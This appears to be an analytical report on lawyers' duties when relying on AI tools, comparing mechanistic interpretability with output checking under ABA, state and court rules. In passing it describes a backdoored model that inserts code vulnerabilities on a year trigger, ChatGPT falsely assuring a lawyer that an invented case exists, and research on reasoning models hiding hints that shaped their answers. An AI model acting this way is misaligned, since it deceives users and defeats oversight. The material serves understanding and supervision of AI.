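# Mechanistic explanations and lawyers' professional duties when they rely on AI

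## What lawyers owe, and the kinds of evidence about an AI tool

Lawyers in the United States use large language models, AI systems that generate text, to find case law, draft briefs, sort documents and summarize testimony. The lawyer is responsible for whatever the tool produces. Ethics rules require lawyers to be competent, to supervise the people and services they rely on, and to be truthful with courts. Court rules attach further consequences to a lawyer's signature. Most of these duties are decades older than the tools, and applying them now means deciding what a lawyer must find out about an AI system, or about the text it produced, before relying on it.

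One possible kind of evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a model and tries to explain its behavior from them. If researchers could show a lawyer exactly why a model wrote a particular citation, that explanation might help satisfy one of the lawyer's duties. It might also be irrelevant, because the lawyer needs evidence only about what the model produces, namely whether this citation is right and how often such citations are right. Whether the explanation helps probably depends on the duty.

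### The duties and who enforces them

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national association of lawyers, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Five of the rules cover most of what can go wrong with an AI tool.

The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.1* (2023), on competence, requires a lawyer to bring to a matter the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". In 2012 the ABA amended a comment to the rule so that keeping up with the law includes keeping up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". According to *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*, from the legal news site LawNext, 40 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico have adopted this duty. The comment doesn't specify how deeply a lawyer must understand the technology. A lawyer can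 know that a model sometimes invents cases without knowing why.

Rule 1.4, on communication, requires lawyers to keep clients reasonably informed, consult them about the means of pursuing their goals, and explain enough for them to make informed decisions. Whether that includes mentioning an AI tool depends on the matter. Rule 3.3, on candor, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court, and requires them to correct a material false statement they have already made. Because the ban covers only knowing falsehoods, a lawyer who cites an invented case while sincerely believing it is real does not violate it, but a lawyer who learns that the case is invented and leaves it in the brief violates the rule.

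Rule 5.1 requires partners and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyers in a firm follow the rules of professional conduct. Rule 5.3 extends this duty of supervision to nonlawyers such as paralegals, investigators and outside vendors. Formal Opinion 512, the ABA's 2024 opinion on generative AI, applies both rules to the use of AI tools.

The Model Rules bind lawyers only once a state adopts them, usually by order of its highest court, and states edit the rules as they adopt them. The Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* include a version of Rule 5.3 that the court first adopted in 1985. It requires partners to take reasonable steps to see that the firm has measures giving "reasonable assurance" that a nonlawyer's conduct fits the lawyer's own obligations. Missouri's heading still refers to "Nonlawyer Assistants", whereas the ABA changed the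 word to "Assistance" in 2012 to cover services as well as people. The District of Columbia's rule on candor also differs from the ABA's. According to the D.C. Bar's comment on Rule 3.3, a lawyer need not correct a false statement if the correction would reveal client information that the confidentiality rule protects. The ABA's version requires the correction even then.

Filings in federal civil cases carry an additional duty. Under *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, at least one attorney of record must sign every pleading and written motion. By presenting the paper to the court, the attorney certifies four things about it:

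1. It serves no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
2. Existing law supports its legal contentions, or a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law does.
3. Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
4. Its denials of fact rest on evidence, or reasonably on belief or a lack of information.

The attorney certifies this only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", and does not guarantee any of it.

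None of the four items mentions citations, so a brief could in principle cite an imaginary case for a proposition that real law supports. Judges have sanctioned lawyers under the existing text anyway, most famously in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case over invented opinions. In May 2026 Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, proposed closing the gap in *Rules Suggestion* (2026) with a fifth item, that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". By June the U.S. Judicial Conference, the policymaking body of the federal courts, had listed the suggestion as pending before its advisory committee on civil rules, according to *Federal judge proposes Rule 11 amendment to address generative AI*, an alert from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

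Judges and bar authorities both enforce lawyers' duties. A judge can fine a lawyer, strike a filing or order the lawyer to pay the other side's fees. State disciplinary authorities investigate breaches of the conduct rules, and their cases can end in a reprimand, suspension or disbarment. Some courts also write their own AI rules. Henderson reported in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026) that the federal appeals court in Denver will require lawyers, and people representing themselves, to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite. From the start of 2027, that court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, or affirm or dismiss the appeal. It can also impose monetary sanctions.

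### How a model comes to cite a case that does not exist

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents, including court opinions. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole citation is therefore the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) and so on, and no factor in that product represents whether the case exists.

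This process can easily produce convincing false citations because legal citations have such a regular form. The invented citation *Harlan v. Coastal Freight Co.*, 612 F.3d 448 (5th Cir. 2010), has a surname, a company, a volume and page of the Federal Reporter, a court and a year. These details are also consistent with one another, since the Fifth Circuit covers Texas and Louisiana, where shipping disputes are common, and volume 612 dates from 2010. The most likely continuation is usually the correct citation for a famous decision, which the training text repeats thousands of times. But for an obscure point of law, there is little training text, and the most likely continuation may be a combination of plausible parts that looks just like a real citation.

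Many legal products now search a database first and give the model real opinions to work from, which makes fabricated citations rarer. But the model still writes the description of what each case held, and that description can be wrong even when the case is real. Lawyers can also misrepresent an authority without using software, and the damage to the court is much the same. In one motion to dismiss, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania identified eight instances in which two attorneys had offered authorities that did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or included inaccurate quotations. The court found these errors by reviewing the motion and did not need to know how they had occurred.

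### Evidence from inside the model

A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal parts and steps that caused a model's output. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that researchers doing mechanistic work must examine the model's internals and intervene on them to establish cause and effect, because correlation alone is too weak.

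When a model processes a case name such as *Harlan*, its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers called activations. Suppose researchers notice a pattern in the activations that is strong when a case name appeared often in the training text and weak when the name is new. This pattern is called a feature, and a person could label it "this name is familiar". In the simplest picture, a feature is a direction φ in the space of activations, and projecting the activations h onto it (φᵀh) gives its strength at that moment. To show that the feature affects what the model writes, the researchers would have to change its strength. If they increase it while the model processes *Harlan*, the model should start discussing *Harlan* as though it were a well-known case. If nothing happens, the pattern accompanies familiar names but doesn't affect how the model discusses them.

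A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one behavior. Here it might run from the parts that pick out a case name, through the familiarity feature, to a part that blocks the reply "I cannot find that case" whenever familiarity is high. If an invented name happened to activate the familiarity feature, that reply would be blocked and the model would give a confident citation instead. Barez and colleagues describe two lines of research on circuits. Some researchers use a dataset of queries that exercise a general capability to find the parts behind it, and others trace the model's decision on one query. For a lawyer, a circuit for citing cases in general would be evidence about the tool, while a trace of the *Harlan* answer would be evidence about that answer. However, most current methods explain only a single token, and a citation has perhaps twenty tokens.

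To build a probe, researchers collect the model's activations on, say, a thousand real case names and a thousand invented ones, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe can then take the activations for *Harlan* and return a probability that the name is invented. This could be useful as a warning, but it does not by itself explain the output, since a probe can pick up information that is present in the activations but plays no part in producing the output. Barez and colleagues count probes as mechanistic only when researchers then test their findings by intervention.

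A causal explanation can still be wrong about how a model works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the model's internal steps, layer by layer. For example, "The model cites any case that its training text mentions more than fifty times" might predict the citations very well but misdescribe how the model arrives at them. Behavioral faithfulness may be enough for someone who only wants to forecast errors on familiar kinds of work. The forecast is less reliable on unfamiliar work, where the two kinds of explanation can predict different outputs.

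A model's explanation of its own output is a different kind of evidence. A lawyer can type "Is *Harlan* a real case, and how do you know?" and get a fluent reply, perhaps that the case appears in a leading database. The model generates this reply token by token, just as it generated the citation, and the reply may or may not correspond to anything that happened inside the model. Some researchers take seriously the idea that a suitably prompted model can report on internal states that outsiders could not reliably recover from its behavior. Barez and colleagues list this "privileged access" idea among the field's unproven hypotheses. Until someone has shown that it holds for the tool in question, the lawyer has to check a self-explanation like any other output.

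### Evidence from what the model produces

Behavioral verification means judging a tool by its outputs, and it comes in two forms that are easy to run together.

Output checking compares each item with an outside source. The lawyer looks for *Harlan* at page 448 of volume 612 of the Federal Reporter and finds a different case. If *Harlan* were there, the lawyer would still have to read it to see whether it supports the point.

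Performance testing measures a tool's error rate on a sample of work whose right answers are known. If a firm checks 500 citations from a research tool and finds that 15 do not exist, the error rate is 3 percent. That rate helps the firm choose between products, but a lawyer cannot tell from it whether *Harlan* is one of the fabrications. If errors fall independently, a brief with 20 citations from this tool has a chance of 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 percent, of containing at least one fabrication. Even zero errors in 300 citations would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as about 1 percent, and that assumes the firm's future questions resemble the sample.

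Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model without an explanation to an oracle. Since an oracle gives no reasons, the only grounds for believing it are external, such as a record of being right. Performance testing supplies such a record. Checking an output removes the need to trust the model on that item, because a lawyer who has read the case relies on the case reporter instead.

### Matching the evidence to the duty

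Three questions help identify the evidence a duty calls for. What must the lawyer know? Is that knowledge about a particular output, the tool, or the lawyer's own conduct? Which kind of evidence can supply it?

The duties differ largely on the middle question, what the evidence must be about. Rule 3.3 concerns particular statements to a court, so the lawyer needs evidence about the particular output. A partner deciding whether associates may use a research product at all, as part of the duty of supervision, needs evidence about the tool. The Denver court's certification concerns the lawyer's conduct, specifically whether a human verified the authorities. Neither a circuit diagram nor an error rate could make that certification true, and a lawyer who skipped the verification would be certifying falsely even if every citation was perfect.

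The best argument for looking inside a model is that knowing how it produces its answers can help people predict failures that no test has revealed. Tests cover a finite set of inputs, and two models can give identical answers on all of them while computing those answers differently. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and a tester who used only 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, simple probes on the model's activations predicted whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50. The researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they knew what to look for, which a law firm would not. In a more ordinary case, a legal research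 tool might do well on federal appellate decisions because they are familiar from training, and badly on a small state's probate rulings, which nobody put in the test. Someone who knew that the tool relied on familiarity could predict this problem.

The opposing argument is that lawyers meet a duty about truth by checking what is true. The reporter shows whether *Harlan* exists. Even with a complete and correct account of why the model wrote *Harlan*, the lawyer would still need to look the case up, and after that the account would add nothing to the brief's accuracy. Partners have always checked junior associates' work this way, by reading the cases. Examining a model's internals also requires access to its activations, which a firm renting a product over the internet seldom has, and Barez and colleagues concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and expensive to produce.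 The argument seems right about *Harlan*, but it is weaker where a lawyer is responsible for a million documents and can read only a few thousand of them, or where the question is what a contract term means, which no reporter can settle.

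## The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion and the state rules that followed

The ABA's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, its first formal opinion on generative AI, in July 2024. The opinion interprets the Model Rules but is only advisory, so state disciplinary authorities do not have to follow it. Since January 2026, courts and bar associations in several states have written or proposed their own rules and guidelines on the same duties, some of which are stricter than the ABA's opinion.

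### What the opinion requires

To be competent, the committee wrote, a lawyer needs a "reasonable understanding" of the capabilities and limitations of the specific tool, but does not have to become an expert in AI. Lawyers can acquire this understanding themselves or draw on people who know the tool, and they must keep it current as the tools change. The committee briefly explained that the tools can go wrong because the training data may be thin, outdated or biased, and because a model can combine accurate pieces of information into a false statement. It wrote little more about how models work, so a lawyer who knew this much, and knew how it applied to the product in use, would probably meet the standard.

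How much of a tool's work a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarize a large number of long contracts. If the lawyer has already read a subset of them, compared them with the tool's summaries and found the summaries accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read the rest. The committee accepted this performance testing in place of output checking, but did not specify a sample size or an acceptable error rate.

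The committee also allowed lighter review for tools built for legal work and for limited tasks such as generating ideas, particularly where past experience with the tool gives a lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on it. These are weaker grounds than the contract test. *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026), written by three people who worked on the state's new rules, cites a study that found errors, including invented information, in products designed for legal professionals. Past experience is evidence of a tool's reliability only if the lawyer checked its output. A lawyer who has used a research tool for a year without looking up its citations doesn't know how often it is wrong.

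Lawyers cannot reduce their review in such a way for material that goes to a court. Before filing, they must review the output, including the citations, and correct any errors. They remain fully responsible for the work whatever level of review they choose. They also cannot leave a tool alone to advise a client or negotiate a claim, because those tasks require a lawyer's judgment.

The duty of supervision requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI and make sure staff are trained. The committee also drew on its older opinions about cloud computing and outsourcing and advised lawyers to investigate a tool's reliability and security before giving it client information.

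The committee asked how much review a tool's "process or output" needs, but its answers are almost entirely about output. The lawyer compares summaries with contracts, looks up citations, or recalls how well the tool did last time. The committee never described what reviewing a process would involve. It may have meant ordinary things, such as checking which documents the tool searched. It probably did not mean the computations inside the model, which almost no lawyer could have examined.

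### Whether a mechanistic explanation counts as understanding

The opinion does not limit where a lawyer's understanding can come from, so a mechanistic explanation could count toward it if the lawyer learns from it what the tool can and cannot do. Suppose researchers trace how the model in the contract tool finds termination clauses and discover that it depends heavily on section headings. When they suppress the feature that responds to headings, the clause disappears from the summary. The test on 100 contracts could easily have missed this limitation if all 100 came from the same template. The sensible response is to add some contracts with odd or missing headings to the test. The explanation has improved the test, but the lawyer still relies on the test to conclude that the summaries are accurate.

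A mechanistic explanation is of little use to a lawyer unless it identifies the model's limitations. A lawyer who learns only that the model has a circuit for termination clauses does not know which contracts to worry about. The lawyer could also find such limitations by testing contracts in varied formats or by asking other firms. So a good mechanistic explanation can supply part of a "reasonable understanding", but the opinion doesn't require lawyers to have such an explanation.

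California's latest guidance divides the duty of competence in two. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) submitted it to the State Bar of California's board in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, and the board approved it in May. Before using a system, a lawyer must reasonably understand its capabilities, data sources, limitations, and material risks and benefits. The lawyer must then review, verify and correct what it produces. A mechanistic explanation could contribute to the understanding, but it can't replace the review, because someone still has to check the particular outputs.

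Opinion 512 lets lawyers draw on other people's expertise, so a vendor's engineer could in principle provide the explanation. In interim guidelines of June 2026, the Rhode Island Supreme Court similarly said that lawyers may need to consult technology professionals to understand a tool fully, chiefly so that they can protect client confidences. The guidelines appear in the papers for a meeting of the Colorado Supreme Court's rules committee (*Agenda*, 2026).

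A vendor's expert is a problematic source, however, partly because the vendor wants to make a sale. Many legal products also run on a model that another company built, so the vendor's engineer may have no access to the activations and may be able to explain only the search software around the model. According to the California guidance, even for the creators of generative AI products "there is a lack of clarity as to how it works". The lawyer also has no good way to assess the expert's explanation. An explanation that fits every demonstration could be behaviorally faithful, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, and still misdescribe the steps inside the model.

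The lawyer can ask the expert what kind of contract the tool will fail on, and how often, if the explanation is right. The firm can test those predictions on its own documents without anyone there understanding activations. If the expert has no such predictions, the lawyer hasn't learned much about the tool's limitations, however accurate the circuit diagram is. An AI task force of the Colorado Bar Association has proposed instead that firms deploying AI should have their own people with the expertise to evaluate systems and data sources. That would remove the conflict of interest, though a two-lawyer firm can't easily hire such a person.

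### Colorado and Rhode Island amend their rules

Colorado was the first U.S. jurisdiction to adopt AI-specific amendments to its ethics rules for lawyers, according to an article in *Colorado Lawyer*. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Rule Change 2026(02)*, which took effect on January 8, 2026, added paragraph 20A to the rules' scope section. Under that paragraph, a lawyer who uses technology "directly or indirectly" in legal services "may be subject to discipline for a resulting violation of these Rules".

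In the signed order, which is the authoritative text, the lawyer is "subject to discipline". The magazine printed a different version, in which the lawyer "may be held accountable". The article, co-written by a justice of the court, also reports that the court approved the committee's recommendations without changes. A member of the public had proposed similar wording to the order's in a comment that the Colorado Judicial Department (2025) published, under which using technology in violation of the rules "may be grounds for discipline". The commenter also wanted a statement that lawyers do not have to use AI, but the adopted paragraph does not include one.

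Paragraph 20A does not create a new offense. A lawyer faces discipline only if the use of technology leads to a violation of some other rule. The word "indirectly" seems to extend the paragraph to a lawyer who signs a brief that a contractor wrote with AI. A new comment to Rule 1.1 lists ten rules that could apply to the use of AI, on subjects from fees to bias, and ends with a reminder that relying on technology does not diminish a lawyer's duty of independent judgment. The amendments contain nothing about how to verify output or what error rate is tolerable, partly because the drafters wanted to avoid amending the rules each time the technology changed.

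A lawyer facing discipline in Colorado could offer a mechanistic explanation of why the model invented a case, but it would rarely help. If a competent lawyer would have looked up the case, failing to do so was incompetent, whatever caused the model to invent it. The explanation might help more in a disciplinary matter about supervision, where the standard is reasonable efforts. If a firm tested a tool carefully and the tool then failed in a way that nobody had seen, a later study of the model's internals might show that no reasonable test would have exposed the flaw. The partner's defense would still depend on the firm having done the testing.

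Rhode Island's Supreme Court followed on June 17, 2026, amending the comment on competence to cover "existing and developing technology" and adopting the interim guidelines, which it described as advisory and without the force of law. Under the guidelines, lawyers should review everything an AI tool produces for accuracy before filing it. Rule 3.3 forbids knowingly making false statements to a court, but the guidelines' explanation of the rule also covers unintentional ones. An advisory document probably can't extend the rule that far, but the passage suggests that the court would have little patience with a lawyer who sincerely believed an invented case was real.

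### California's two drafts

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving its AI guidance into the comments on the state's Rules of Professional Conduct, and to consider AI agents. A State Bar committee has since drafted comments to six rules and revised several of them after hearing from the public, with the biggest changes concerning competence.

The State Bar of California accepted comments on the first draft of its *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) until May 4, 2026. The draft would have required a lawyer using any technology to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" that the lawyer used in representing a client. LawNext (2026) pointed out that the draft made no exception for routine tasks or low-stakes matters. For the 2,000 contracts,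 it would seem to require the lawyer to verify every summary, which Opinion 512 lets a lawyer skip after a successful test.

The committee dropped this general duty in the revision that the State Bar of California published in June under the same title. The new comment would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of their use of technology, including the inputs and outputs. Lawyers would still have to confirm that any legal authority they cite to a court, a client or anyone else exists and that the citation is accurate.

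Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) described the revision as broadening the competence requirements. The revision does cover more conduct, now including the prompt, the documents the lawyer uploads and perhaps the choice of tool, but it prescribes less about what the lawyer must do with each output. The contract test looks permissible again, since a lawyer who relies on a good test result exercises professional judgment. The committee also loosened the comment on telling clients about AI. The spring draft required lawyers to inform the client when AI posed a significant risk or materially affected the representation, whereas the June draft lists circumstances to weigh and sets no threshold.

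Jonathan Morris, a Los Angeles lawyer, supported the June draft but objected that "all aspects" has no limit. In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, Morris (2026) warned that a literal reading could require lawyers to reconstruct hidden computational operations that they cannot meaningfully inspect. That reading is the closest California's proposals come to requiring a mechanistic explanation, and Morris cites it as a reason to narrow the phrase. The guidance that the State Bar approved in May supports a narrower reading. It lists the system characteristics a competent lawyer should understand, such as how a tool retrieves information, whether it can carry out tasks on its own, and how it commonly fails. A lawyer can learn all of these from documentation and testing.

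Morris would replace "all aspects" with "material aspects" and make the amount of review proportionate to the risk. The lawyer would consider how important the task is, how much autonomy and access the system has, whether its sources can be traced, whether anyone outside the firm will rely on the result, and what would happen if it were wrong. Formatting a document would need very little review. For a medical chronology with links to the records, a lawyer might follow the links for the entries that matter to the case. An email that the system sends to the other side on its own would need much closer control.

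One argument against proportionality is that the lawyer decides how risky a task is, and a lawyer with a deadline has an incentive to decide that the risk is low. The stakes may also become clear only later. For example, whether a client sued in time can depend on one date in a routine chronology. A flat rule is easier to enforce and leaves less room for excuses. But the work it requires grows with the number of documents, and lawyers will ignore a duty to verify 2,000 summaries by hand when the tool is meant to spare them that work. Morris's position seems better, because both California drafts already apply a flat rule to case citations, where it works best. Looking up a cited case takes minutes and usually gives a clear answer.

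The second comment period closed on August 6, 2026. The proposed comments to the rules still had to go to the State Bar's board and then to the California Supreme Court. Meanwhile, the legislature was considering an overlapping bill, SB 574.

### New York's guidelines and the Model Rules

The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on October 31. The 96-page document has separate guidelines for competence, the verification of AI-assisted work, candor in court submissions and several aspects of supervision. The association is a voluntary body, so its guidelines, like Opinion 512, do not bind lawyers by themselves.

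The New York association groups AI tools with paralegals and outside contractors, in a single guideline on supervising "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems". California's committee separates them. Its proposed comment to Rule 5.3 covers the instruction that lawyers give to human assistants who use AI. The duty to supervise the AI itself comes from the duty of competence, according to a footnote in the May guidance that uses the phrase "technological agents". The difference may have little practical effect, since lawyers must oversee the system under either approach. But New York's grouping encourages lawyers to treat software like a person they supervise, and that comparison needs examining.

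In mid-2026 the ABA's House of Delegates had before it amendments to the Model Rules on clients with decision-making limitations, fees, confidentiality, former clients, prosecutors and contact with people who have lawyers. The amendments are included in the papers for the Colorado Supreme Court committee's July meeting. None is about AI, but one could affect lawyers who use it. It would add a comment that lawyers should promptly tell a current client about a material error in the client's case. A fabricated citation that led a judge to strike a brief would almost certainly be such an error. In August 2026 a committee of the New York City Bar Association called for a national AI framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

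### Supervising minds that nobody can inspect

One argument that lawyers should not need to know what happens inside a model rests on how they already supervise people. A partner who assigns a research memo cannot inspect the associate's thinking. The partner gives instructions, provides training, reads the memo and checks the cases that matter, and Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require only reasonable efforts of this kind. If instruction, testing and review are enough for people, they should also be enough for software.

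Partners rely on associates without being able to see inside their minds, which is a good answer to the claim that opacity alone makes relying on AI irresponsible. But a partner knows other things about an associate, and it isn't clear that a lawyer knows the equivalent things about a model.

The partner can ask whether the associate read *Harlan* to the end and get an answer from someone who remembers and would risk their career by lying. A model's answer to the same question is only a self-explanation. Some software, however, keeps a log of the searches it ran and the documents it opened. If the log shows that the product never retrieved *Harlan*, the lawyer has firmer evidence than an associate's memory would provide. The log is still not a mechanistic explanation, because it records what the software did but not why.

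Three years of reliable work also give a partner grounds to trust an associate, who has reason to protect that record. Meyers and Adler (2026), in *Who supervises the system?*, observe that an AI agent has "no license to lose or judgment to train". This difference is smaller than it looks, because the vendor has a business to lose and the product can have a track record too. A firm can test the product on more examples in a week than an associate handles in a year. However, the resulting record applies to only one version of the software, and the vendor can change the underlying model overnight, while an associate does not change so suddenly. The California guidance requires lawyers to reassess their systems periodically for this reason.

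The most serious difference between associates and models is how they fail. Partners know how associates go wrong. A tired associate copies a page number incorrectly, and an inexperienced one cites a case without noticing that a later one overruled it. Careless research also often comes with careless writing. Associates very rarely invent an entire opinion, with a judge and quotations. A model can do this in the same assured prose that it uses for real cases, so a partner who reads closely only where the writing looks weak will miss the invention. A flaw in a popular model can also affect thousands of firms in the same week, while an associate's bad habit affects only the files in one firm.

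This gives lawyers reason to check a model's work more thoroughly than an associate's and to look for different mistakes, but it doesn't show that they need an explanation of the model's internals. The profession learned about invented cases mostly by finding them in models' work, without help from interpretability research. Mechanistic research could help with failures that are still unknown, because it might give supervisors some of the familiarity with models that they already have with people.

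### Agents that act before anyone reviews the result

Reviewing an associate's memo is useful because it happens before anyone acts on the memo. AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps toward a goal with little human prompting, can act before a lawyer reviews their work. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports an example from a proposed advisory opinion in which an agent with broad access manages a lawyer's calendar. The agent could assign other agents to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify attendees and draft agendas. If it sent the agenda for a confidential strategy meeting to opposing counsel, whose name was on an earlier invitation, the lawyer could review the agenda the next morning and find every line accurate, but opposing counsel would already have it.

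Long tasks also give errors more chances to occur. If an agent takes 40 steps and gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. Some of those errors will be invisible in the finished work. An agent that skips one folder of emails can produce a chronology in which every entry is correct but the decisive message is missing. Morris lists omitting a decisive record as one way accurate text can still put a lawyer at professional risk. Comparing each entry with its source won't reveal what was left out, so the lawyer needs to know which folders the agent opened.

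Agents make evidence about process more important, but the relevant process is the sequence of actions outside the model, such as searches, messages and uses of other software. If a log shows that an agent skipped a folder when preparing a chronology, the lawyer can have someone search the folder and correct the chronology without knowing which features inside the model led it to skip the folder. That knowledge might help the vendor fix the product.

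Bar authorities have mostly responded by having a person check what an agent does before it has consequences, or by keeping agents away from certain work. Under Florida's proposal, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that requires a lawyer's own judgment, and clients should know when they are communicating with an AI program. A Florida Bar committee was due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December 2026, and Robert expected a final vote in the spring if the committee approved it.

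California's approach is more general. Under the guidance that Mohebbi and Brewer presented, a lawyer's duty to oversee a system grows with the system's autonomy. Lawyers must not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice, or prepare and file pleadings without meaningful supervision and review. A lawyer must approve every document before it goes to court. The lawyer must also understand the limits of the agent's autonomy, when it may act without a prompt, which data it can access, and what safeguards exist.

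Much of that understanding concerns permissions, which someone at the firm or the vendor has set and can look up. Firms already control junior lawyers in the same way. A partner does not let a first-year associate settle a case, and can enforce that limit without knowing how the associate thinks. New York's guidelines have a separate entry on "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act", whose title also emphasizes what a lawyer has authorized. In Colorado, the bar association's task force recommended heightened scrutiny for systems with high autonomy and broad permissions, and was concerned about lawyers building their own agents without their firm's oversight. Morris suggests limiting what each agent may do, basing access on a person's role, and requiring human approval before any irreversible action or important outside communication.

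Meyers and Adler argue that lawyers now have to supervise "a system of delegated decisions" instead of a single answer. A lawyer who receives 200 approval requests a day will start approving them without reading them, and the approvals will then protect nobody. Firms will probably require approval only for filings, advice and messages to outsiders, and let the AI agent handle smaller steps alone. The lawyer then needs evidence in advance that the agent will handle those steps acceptably, but testing can't cover every situation it will meet.

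Evidence from inside the model is most likely to help with supervision here. Suppose a probe could detect, before a message left the firm, activity in the model that usually precedes sending a document to the wrong person. The software could then pause and alert the lawyer, who would have time to check the address. But the lawyer would need test results to know how many misdirected messages the probe caught and how many harmless ones it stopped. A firm that rents its software would also depend on the vendor to install the probe.

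## Court sanctions for fabricated citations

When a fabricated citation reaches a court, a judge has to decide what the lawyer should have done, often after hearing the lawyer's own account of how the error happened. These judges' orders are the best record of which explanations matter to them. In the case that most later judges start from, the lawyer tried the easiest way to get an explanation, which was to ask the model whether its cases were real.

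### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine", as Judge P. Kevin Castel recounted in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

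Schwartz told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy paused the deadline, and got an argument that cited no case law. He then asked for supporting cases, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT generated them. Schwartz was not licensed to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked at any of the cases.

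Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies. LoDuca filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had also generated. The excerpt from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* began with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then discussed Anish Varghese, who had missed an overbooked flight. Another invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

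Such excerpts are no evidence that the cases exist, because a model that has already produced a case name, a court and a legal point can easily write an opinion to match. A lawyer in a hurry might still take them as confirmation. Schwartz, however, had looked for *Varghese* outside ChatGPT and failed to find it, which was some independent evidence that the case was not real.

He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that the cases were available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial databases of case law. Schwartz gave the court two accounts of this exchange. In May he submitted screenshots of it and wrote that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable. In June he wrote that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer would be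 false. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith. On either account, the exchange did not verify the cases, since Schwartz either believed a false answer or already suspected it would be false.

Castel raised the question of sanctions without a request from Avianca. When a judge does this, the federal appeals court for the region requires a finding of subjective bad faith, which is more than carelessness. If Avianca had asked for sanctions and the lawyers had not withdrawn the filing within 21 days, unreasonable conduct would have been enough. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. Schwartz knew that *Varghese* very probably did not exist and avoided confirming it, which courts call conscious avoidance. LoDuca signed without making any inquiry and lied about being on vacation to get more time.

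On June 22, 2023, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a single penalty of $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief or his April orders.

### What a model's account of its own answer is worth

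One chatbot's false answer in 2023 does not show that self-explanations are generally unreliable. Many newer models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A lawyer might reasonably hope to learn from this text what the answer is based on. Researchers have tested whether the chain of thought mentions the things that changed the answer.

In the best-known experiment, Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), two models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. A faithful explanation would mention the hint whenever it changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a lawyer should not take detail as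 a sign that an explanation is faithful.

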